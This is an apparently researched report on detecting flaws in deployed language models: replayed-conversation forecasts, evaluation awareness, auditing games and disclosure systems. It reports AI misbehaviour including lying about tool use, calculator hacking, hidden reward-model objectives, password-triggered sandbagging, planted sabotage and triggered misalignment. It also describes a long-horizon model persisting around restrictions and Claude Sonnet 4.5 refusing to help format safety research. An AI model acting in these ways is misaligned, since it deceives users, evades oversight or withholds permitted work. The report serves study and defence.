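The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

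| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which would have been a valuable warning before the release. It underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, so anyone comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone, when it was about to triple. The forecast for emotional reliance was also falsely reassuring.

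To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates came mainly from the test setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the test replies differed from the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this.

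That explanation is encouraging for the method, but replaying conversations on separate test machines would probably have missed the faults that degraded Claude in August 2025, because those faults were in the servers handling users' requests.

The simulation also replaces only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. A habit that builds up between the new model and a user over many messages therefore has little chance to appear. This could be a serious weakness in detecting problems such as the delusions and dependence that developed in long conversations with GPT-4o. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but OpenAI says multi-turn simulation may be an important area for future work.

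### Finding a flaw nobody has named

The automated search for new misbehavior has succeeded once, by retrospectively detecting calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

The same kind of search found nothing new in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers calculated that it should have detected any new type of misbehavior with a rate above about 0.003%. The rule of three would give a much lower bound of 0.0004%, but it applies only if a single case is enough to detect a behavior. The researchers assumed their search would reliably notice a new type only after ten cases, and they allowed for up to ten new types, any of which could have been missed by chance. At a billion replies a day, a behavior just below their threshold could still occur almost 29,000 times a day.

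The assumption that ten cases are enough is the weakest part of this calculation. As with the goblin metaphors, a reviewing model can miss any number of cases if it doesn't classify the behavior as misbehavior. The search could also find fewer flaws in future models if they reason less openly.

OpenAI now uses replayed conversations in its release reports. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimated rates of harmful content from traffic resembling real use, as it had for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.6 card includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and the company's internal use.

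A company may release a model despite an unfavorable forecast. In simulated coding work for OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the company still released it. Finding a flaw early helps only if the company acts on it, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently than it would with real users if it can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

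Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. First, they gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

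This shows that GPT-5.2 could recognize a test when asked, but not that it thought about whether it was being tested while working. The researchers also searched its private reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs and 0.018% of real conversations. Third, they measured "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 62% to 76% of alignment test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

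Replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones. According to OpenAI, the copy labeled 5.1% of them as tests, slightly below its rate for real conversations. The other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. This strongly supports the method, since the user's words are real and contain few of the clues that reveal an artificial test.

A coding agent's work is harder to replay. The agent may run hundreds of commands on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. To make the results realistic, OpenAI gives this model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to networks. With these aids, the share of simulated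 transcripts that a judge mistook for the real one rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was only guessing.

Newer models may be more likely to recognize a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the difference may reflect Astra's own tendencies rather than flaws in the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on how well the judge can identify simulated transcripts. The judge mistook Astra's simulated transcripts for real ones 42.6% of the time, which suggests they were still fairly realistic. Astra's metagaming rates were also almost the same in simulation and real use.

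In that simulation, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% fewer flags to 57% fewer. This is reassuring, since the advantage should have shrunk if Astra had behaved well only because it recognized some tasks as tests. However, a model could recognize a test without writing that down.

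Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before its release, was more cautious. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its task. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. A model might attack a target it recognizes as fake because the attack would harm nobody. But it might also mistake a real target for a fake one, so the institute couldn't dismiss the attacks.

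### The conversations OpenAI left out

The main forecasts cover only some uses of OpenAI's models. Like the audit that measured calculator hacking, they leave out business accounts, Codex and all API traffic, and therefore integrators' products. They also leave out conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The coding simulations cover employees' work with Codex, but not outside customers' work.

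The omission matters because an integrator's product can differ greatly from ChatGPT. A customer service bot, for instance, has its own system prompt and tools and receives a narrow range of questions. A flaw that is rare in ChatGPT could be common there, and a forecast based on ChatGPT conversations would miss it.

Integrators could replay their own conversations without access to a model's weights, if they keep the conversations and have permission to use them. OpenAI showed that outsiders can get useful results by testing the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from this old data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations.

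Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but not having it made only a modest difference on average. For misalignment categories, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that not having the reasoning mattered much more for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

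They also found a more serious weakness in the public data. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it is a poor substitute for the conversations of a company that sells an agent. Such a company would do better with its own records, even if it has far fewer. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean replays would rule out failure rates above 0.03%, or about three failures a month for a product that handles 10,000 conversations a month.

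OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen 100 times daily. That rate may be tolerable if the failure is an odd metaphor, but not if it helps someone build a weapon.

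Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This would help if the developer can guess which conversations are risky, but it would miss any flaw triggered only by something absent from all the old conversations, such as a new tool or a secret phrase planted in training.

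## Flaws that stay hidden: experiments with planted objectives and rare triggers

Every flaw described so far was eventually found, so the known cases are a biased sample. They leave out the flaws nobody has found yet, which are probably the hardest to find. An average discovery gap based on known cases will therefore be too short.

Suppose a model has ten flaws, of which people find five after one month, three after a year and two after five years. Someone studying the record two years after release will see only eight flaws, with an average time to discovery of about five months, while the average for all ten is about 16 months. The bias is worse for newer models, since a model released six months ago can't yet have a recorded discovery time of more than six months.

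Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, looks for it. Because the organizers know about the flaw, they can count the searches that fail to find it.

### A model with a secret goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. If the reward model overrated answers that mention bottled water, for example, the trained model would recommend bottled water whether or not the user needed it. The trained model also learned to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

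Other researchers later built a replica from an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the replica was trained on synthetic documents, demonstrations of the behavior, and pairs of better and worse answers that taught it not to disclose its goal.

Shenoy and colleagues then attached an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviors it has learned. With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of its 52 biased behaviors, up from 2 without it. Its answers never mentioned trying to score well with a reward model. An auditor with only these answers would have found many of the biased behaviors but not their cause.

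In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI investigator that played the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. The investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

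If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognize which of the ten was right. Anthropic used this game while developing the investigator, so the investigator's success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

The training data and interpretability tools were key to winning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) showed that auditors can succeed without the training data. They trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. They rewarded the first model according to how accurate the reconstruction was. Automated auditors given these descriptions found the cause of the planted misbehavior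 more often than auditors without them, although the descriptions sometimes contained false details.

### What outsiders could find

People who use a closed model through an app or API can't see its training data or internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much this lack of access matters, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a bias toward Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training had made the model less likely to acknowledge the behavior.

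Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and write its system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also make the model begin its replies with many different openings | 51.6% |
| Also have the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
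| Also have the model continue many passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| Also adjust the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Integrators usually have the access listed in the first row, but they can use the methods in the next three only if the API allows them. The last method requires the model's weights, and it made the auditor less successful because the adjusted models often generated false confessions of misbehavior.

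The 35.5% figure overstates how well outsiders would do in real use, because ten guesses count as a success if even one is correct, and nobody would be there to tell them which one was right.

Using only chat, the auditor reliably found flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appeared in ordinary replies. In 60 of 64 investigations, it also found that a model withheld information from users who might harm animals, but it noticed deference to mistaken users, a form of sycophancy, in only 17 of 64. It rarely detected a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An ordinary customer would have had no reason to trigger this behavior by pretending to work at Anthropic.

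The auditor's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The rate fell to 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then gone through training that explicitly penalized confessions.

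Shenoy and colleagues report that introspection adapters raised the success rate on these models to 59%, barely better than the best method in the table. An integrator could use an adapter only with an open-weight model. Developers also commonly use descriptions of a model's internal activity in their audits before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, these descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned one, so a customer reading the reply could not have known this.

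Outsiders can still run experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated investigator that looks for unexpected behavior in a model's replies, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

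This method requires only the ability to send prompts, and each investigation cost about $1 to $2. An integrator could use it on prompts from its own product. But it can explain only behavior that shows up in the replies, so it would probably miss a flaw with a rare trigger.

### Two hours or six weeks

How long auditors need to find a flaw depends heavily on whether the model is hiding it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, examined whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities during tests. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

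A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance. The work totaled the equivalent of six weeks of full-time work by one person.

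The auditors found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both models that were hiding abilities. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

A researcher at Anthropic did much better on an easier test. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that didn't. An automated auditor first produced about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then correctly classified all five models within two hours.

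The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteur models. It flagged incriminating conversations from the other two but left them out of its overall summary, and the average scores of those two models were similar to those of the harmless models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

These saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and some wrote down their intention to sabotage Anthropic. A model that made its sabotage look like honest mistakes would have been much harder to catch. Outside customers would also have had little chance of noticing, because two of the three models committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of replies to ordinary users' coding tasks.

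### Flaws that appear only under a trigger

A trigger is something in a prompt that brings out a behavior the model otherwise doesn't show. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the model misbehaves in a fifth of those. A test of 10,000 random conversations has an 18% chance of including at least one failure. But if an integrator puts the trigger in its product's system prompt, the product will misbehave in a fifth of its conversations.

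Developers can accidentally create such flaws while trying to fix others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment* using emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behavior also starts behaving badly in unrelated ways. This happened with reward hacking in Anthropic's experiment. In other research, models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

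The researchers trained models on harmful examples and applied fixes that other researchers had proposed. They then asked the models questions unrelated to the training, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the harmful examples.

| Harmful examples | Fix | Misconduct in ordinary tests | Misconduct with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes | Mix with four times as many harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
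| Insecure code | Mix with four times as many helpful chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be in a code template |
| Insecure code | Train afterward on 10,000 helpful chats | Near zero | 0.41% with the same template |
| Insecure code | Have users request it for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentioned preparing a class |

The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. Further training on helpful chats came closest to eliminating the problem, but the model still misbehaved about ten times as often with the cue as without it.

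The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, the fix in which the training instructions permit the bad behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When they asked the model its name in that format, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This time most versions of the model rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that a developer looking for triggers would be unlikely to try.

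These were small experiments in which models learned by imitating examples. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, models write their own answers and reason before giving them, and both differences seem to reduce misconduct. For instance, including reasoning in the training examples cut misconduct under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how common hidden triggers are in released models.

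These experiments show why triggers are hard to find without access to the training data. A tester who doesn't know that the data included poisonous fish recipes has no particular reason to ask about fishing trips.

### A search that found no sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, looked for a hidden flaw in models where nobody had planted one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They made each model a research assistant in a simulated AI company and gave it opportunities to sabotage safety research.

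They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few conversations, but people reviewed a sample and judged every one in it to be a false alarm. In most of these, the model had made a poor choice for a plausible reason.

The tests did show that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, particularly if it would reduce a model's autonomy or involved the model's own training. This also happened in real work, when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of the researchers format text for the study itself. It said it didn't want to assist with research involving deception.

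The institute called its results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage research. It could not rule out that a model would sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection, or under some trigger the tests didn't include. The scenarios covered a limited range of research tasks and no other kinds of sabotage. When asked, the models could often distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use. The institute did not have access to GPT-5's full reasoning.

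### Failures found in limited internal use

A company can look for hidden flaws by giving a model to a few closely monitored users before releasing it widely. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, they saw failures that none of the company's existing tests had detected.

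The failures came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together produced a result OpenAI would not have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When the company replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

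This episode is good evidence for releasing models in stages. OpenAI found the failures while it could still withdraw the model from every user and no customer's product depended on it. The episode also shows that tests on short tasks can miss behavior that appears only after hours of work.

However, limited use reveals only the flaws that the first users happen to encounter and the monitors recognize. OpenAI's engineers may never write the kind of system prompt that an airline or a school would use. Internal use also gave no timely warning when OpenAI's models exploited one of its internal systems for over two months.

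### How well planted flaws represent natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find because researchers usually add them in a short, narrow round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes only a small, recognizable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that develops gradually over months of varied training might not leave such a clear trace.

Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter that made models describe a planted behavior in 22% to 26% of answers when researchers had added the behavior after training the adapter, but in 8% to 10% when the behavior was already in the original model. Natural flaws in a newly released model are more like the second case.

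Auditors in these experiments also know there is probably something to find, which makes a positive result more likely to be correct. Suppose a method flags 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. In an experiment where half the models are flawed, a flagged model has an 80% chance of being flawed. If only one model in 50 has a serious hidden flaw, the chance is about 8%. Most alarms would be false, and the auditors might reasonably stop investigating before they reached a real flaw.

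But planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers often train the model to deny or hide the flaw, whereas GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.1's goblins were plainly visible. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to hide its abilities doesn't need to reason about doing so. A model that developed the same behavior by itself might plan it in its reasoning, where a monitor could read it.

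The direct evidence on natural flaws is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools that had helped auditors find planted flaws. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would stop a naturally occurring behavior, and none of the tools improved its predictions. Success with planted flaws therefore doesn't guarantee success with natural ones, though the tools may still help auditors, since predicting the effect of a prompt change is different from finding an unknown flaw.

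Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it had wrongly inferred the user was a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The tool helped them find the cause, but anyone who received an answer in the wrong language could already see the flaw.

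## How a discovered flaw reaches the companies that built on the model

Finding a flaw helps users only if someone who can act on it hears about it. The model's developer needs to know, and so do companies whose products run on the model and other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Often only one of them finds out, or none do.

### From the finder to the developer

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Some of the systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest belong to security organizations and public databases of AI incidents. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know about the options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or couldn't tell which one to use for a given flaw. One developer may have two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports.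 Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

The developers' forms are also poorly suited to behavioral flaws. Three of the four that Longpre and colleagues examined accept only vulnerabilities, a term that usually refers to security weaknesses. The fourth is OpenAI's form for reporting content. A user who found GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025 had no security weakness to report, and might not have thought of using a content form to report excessive praise.

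Many people post on social media instead. This can work well, as when Altman replied on X to a complaint about GPT-4o on the day of the release. But flaws that make a good screenshot get more attention there, and GPT-5.1's pretended web searches did not make one. Posting a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, can also do harm, because it shows attackers how to use the prompt before the developer can respond.

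Posts also tend to leave out details engineers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through a website, the API or another company's product. Most of the formal systems collect only the model's name. Missing details make it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same problem, a difficulty Anthropic had with the complaints of August 2025. But asking for every detail makes a form longer. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and one run by the research organization MITRE has 53, which few people will complete for a flaw that merely annoys them.

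### When a panel judged the reports

A developer can also invite reports and pay for good ones. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 bug bounty for OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn money, the 495 participants had to show that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel that included members of OLMo's safety program judged the results and decided what to change in the model's documentation.

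This standard suits behavioral flaws better than a security form does, because the finder only has to show that the model behaves in a way its documentation should have disclosed, without breaking into anything. The result is also public, so an integrator can read about the flaw even if nobody fixes it. But the developer's staff were judging reports about their own model, and a company with more to lose might set a higher bar for admitting a problem.

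### From one developer to another

Different companies' models often share flaws. Some jailbreaks work on many models, and Cheng and colleagues found social sycophancy in all 11 leading models they tested. Someone who finds such a flaw usually has to report it to each company separately, using forms with different questions and definitions of harm.

Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. A company gains little by helping a rival fix its model, and it may not want to reveal its own model's weakness. If the finder reports a flaw to only one company, the others may have to discover it themselves.

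FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built to address this, lets a finder write one report and send it to many organizations. It begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Answering yes to the third question stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be illegal. Six fields are mandatory, though a detailed report can fill up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the model named. The finder can send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, or just download it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

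FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including flattery. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, and several organizations have promised to connect their own systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped the team fix confusing wording. But nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

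An easier form could also worsen the problem of weak reports. If sending a report to ten companies takes no more effort than sending it to one, all ten will receive more weak reports, and each needs staff to read them. The developer must still agree that the behavior is a flaw, which a better form can't ensure.

### From the developer to integrators

FLARE-AI does not yet solve the problem for integrators. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through API dependencies to future work.

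Developers know which customers call a model through their API, so they could often warn integrators directly. OpenAI did something close to this with its notice about the image encoding bug of September 2026. But it disclosed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking in the system card for GPT-5.4, which a company still using GPT-5.1 had little reason to read.

Information about flaws also doesn't travel easily from these companies back to the model's developer. Customers complain to the company whose product they use, and that company may not realize that the model is at fault. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of a problem can be scattered among developers, cloud providers and integrators, so that no single company can see them all.

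Suppose ten retailers run support bots on the same model, and an update makes it misstate refund deadlines. Each retailer receives two complaints a week about the deadlines and assumes its own instructions to the bot are unclear. None of them tells the developer, which would have found 20 such complaints a week hard to ignore.

### How an integrator can detect a change

An integrator does not have to wait for a warning. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. It works as follows:

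1. Choose a set of prompts and a way to score each reply from 0 to 1 for one behavior, such as toxicity.
2. Collect the baseline model's replies and score them.
3. Send the same prompts to the current model and score its replies too.
4. After each prompt or batch of prompts, update a running total of the evidence that the two sets of scores differ.
5. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

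The evidence works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model has changed. A small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts, places the bets. Each new prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε

Here *b* is the baseline reply's score and *b*′ is the current reply's score. The network's output φ is higher for scores it has learned to associate with the baseline. The tolerance ε is how much change the integrator will accept.

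If the model hasn't changed, neither set of scores tends to be higher, so the gambler's wins and losses tend to cancel out. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 5%, so an integrator that raises an alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. With an ordinary statistical test, checking the result after every prompt and stopping when it looks significant would raise that risk.

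If the model has changed, the network learns to make winning bets. Suppose the money grows by an average of 1% per prompt when the tolerance is zero. It then reaches $20 after about 300 prompts, because 1.01³⁰¹ is about 20. With a tolerance of 0.0038, growth slows to about 0.6% and the test needs about 490 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01, the money tends to shrink and the test will probably never raise an alarm. This is intended, because the integrator has decided to accept a change of that size.

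Richter and colleagues tested the method on three small open models whose safety training they had partly undone. Using up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes in toxicity, and larger changes took fewer prompts. When both samples came from the same model, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, it nearly always detected within 100 samples that one model translated differently from another. The second model was better at translation, so an improvement can also trigger an alarm, and someone still has to judge whether the change is bad.

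Repeated audits need a stricter threshold. An integrator that runs a new test every week at the 5% level could have two or three false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to $1,000 cuts the risk of a false alarm to 0.1% per test, or about 5% over the year. In the example with 1% growth, detection would then take about 690 prompts rather than 300, but the extra prompts may be justified if people take the alarms seriously as a result.

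The method is especially useful to integrators that pin a model version, because they can compare the new version with the old one before switching.

### Why a flaw present from the start goes unnoticed

The audit compares the model with its own past behavior rather than with a standard of good behavior. If an integrator had adopted GPT-5.1 and collected its baseline on release day, the baseline would already have included pretended searches. Later samples would have looked the same, so the audit would not have flagged them. The integrator might have noticed a change only when it moved to GPT-5.2 and most of the pretended searches disappeared.

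Richter and colleagues note that the method isn't designed to catch changes that appear only under a rare trigger either.

The integrator must also choose a behavior to audit and have a way to score it. An audit of toxicity would not have detected GPT-5.1's goblins. Hallucination and deception are harder to score than toxicity, because a reply may look fine to anyone who doesn't know the facts or what the model did.

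A sensible integrator would therefore have people read some of the baseline replies before treating them as normal, so that the audit can measure changes from a standard someone has examined.

### Who notices silent failures

Two studies from 2026 suggest that human readers still catch many failures that automated checks miss, though both have serious weaknesses.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examined 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built on models from several providers. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. In each incident, something failed while the automated indicators stayed green. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of them.

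In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved some notes in a file that the surrounding software treated as a control file. The software then prompted the model to answer every message with a short code, which the software removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system was blocking it. The operating system was also blocking the tools meant to diagnose the failure, and the monitoring software recorded their empty results as normal.

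A third incident was harder to recognize. Error messages got into text that a model was supposed to summarize, and the model confidently reported a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face. An integrator's customers could receive a similar false report even if the model behaved exactly as its developer expected, because the fault was in the text the software gave it.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterward would have at least partly prevented 13 from happening again. This supports turning each discovered failure into a test, though it gives little reason to expect the tests to catch the next one.

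The 70% figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and it includes only failures that the automated checks had missed. The study leaves out failures that nobody had found by its end, so 60 days may not be the true maximum. Wu and Claude, which helped run the system and drafted the paper, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. Most of the failures came from the software around the model, so they are weak evidence of how long flaws in a model last.

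Bajaj takes a broader but less detailed approach and classifies 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Bajaj also invented 14 composite cases based on common failure patterns, but these aren't evidence of how often such failures happen.

Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labeled the type of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time, but did not check whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation systems, which Bajaj defines as always silent. Without that category, the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The incidents come largely from court records, regulators and news reports, which overrepresent serious harm. Some did not involve a language model, such as the British Post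 Office's faulty accounting system. The bibliography also dates four papers to 2025 that, according to their preprint numbers, appeared in mid-2026.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. This figure is probably a better guide to the value of human reports, because the researchers did not limit the sample to failures that monitors had missed. But many incidents in cloud services are outages or slow replies, and monitors are likely to be worse at catching flattery or invented facts.

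### What companies must report by law

Several governments now require AI companies to report certain incidents. The rules differ in which incidents count, how fast the company must act, and when the time limit starts.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Start of the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 2 days for major infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The provider becomes aware of the incident | Originally due in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay its high-risk rules |
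| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Voluntary, but supports a legal duty that began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident, or the imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
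| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer determines that an incident occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so; for the shorter deadline, it discovers the danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

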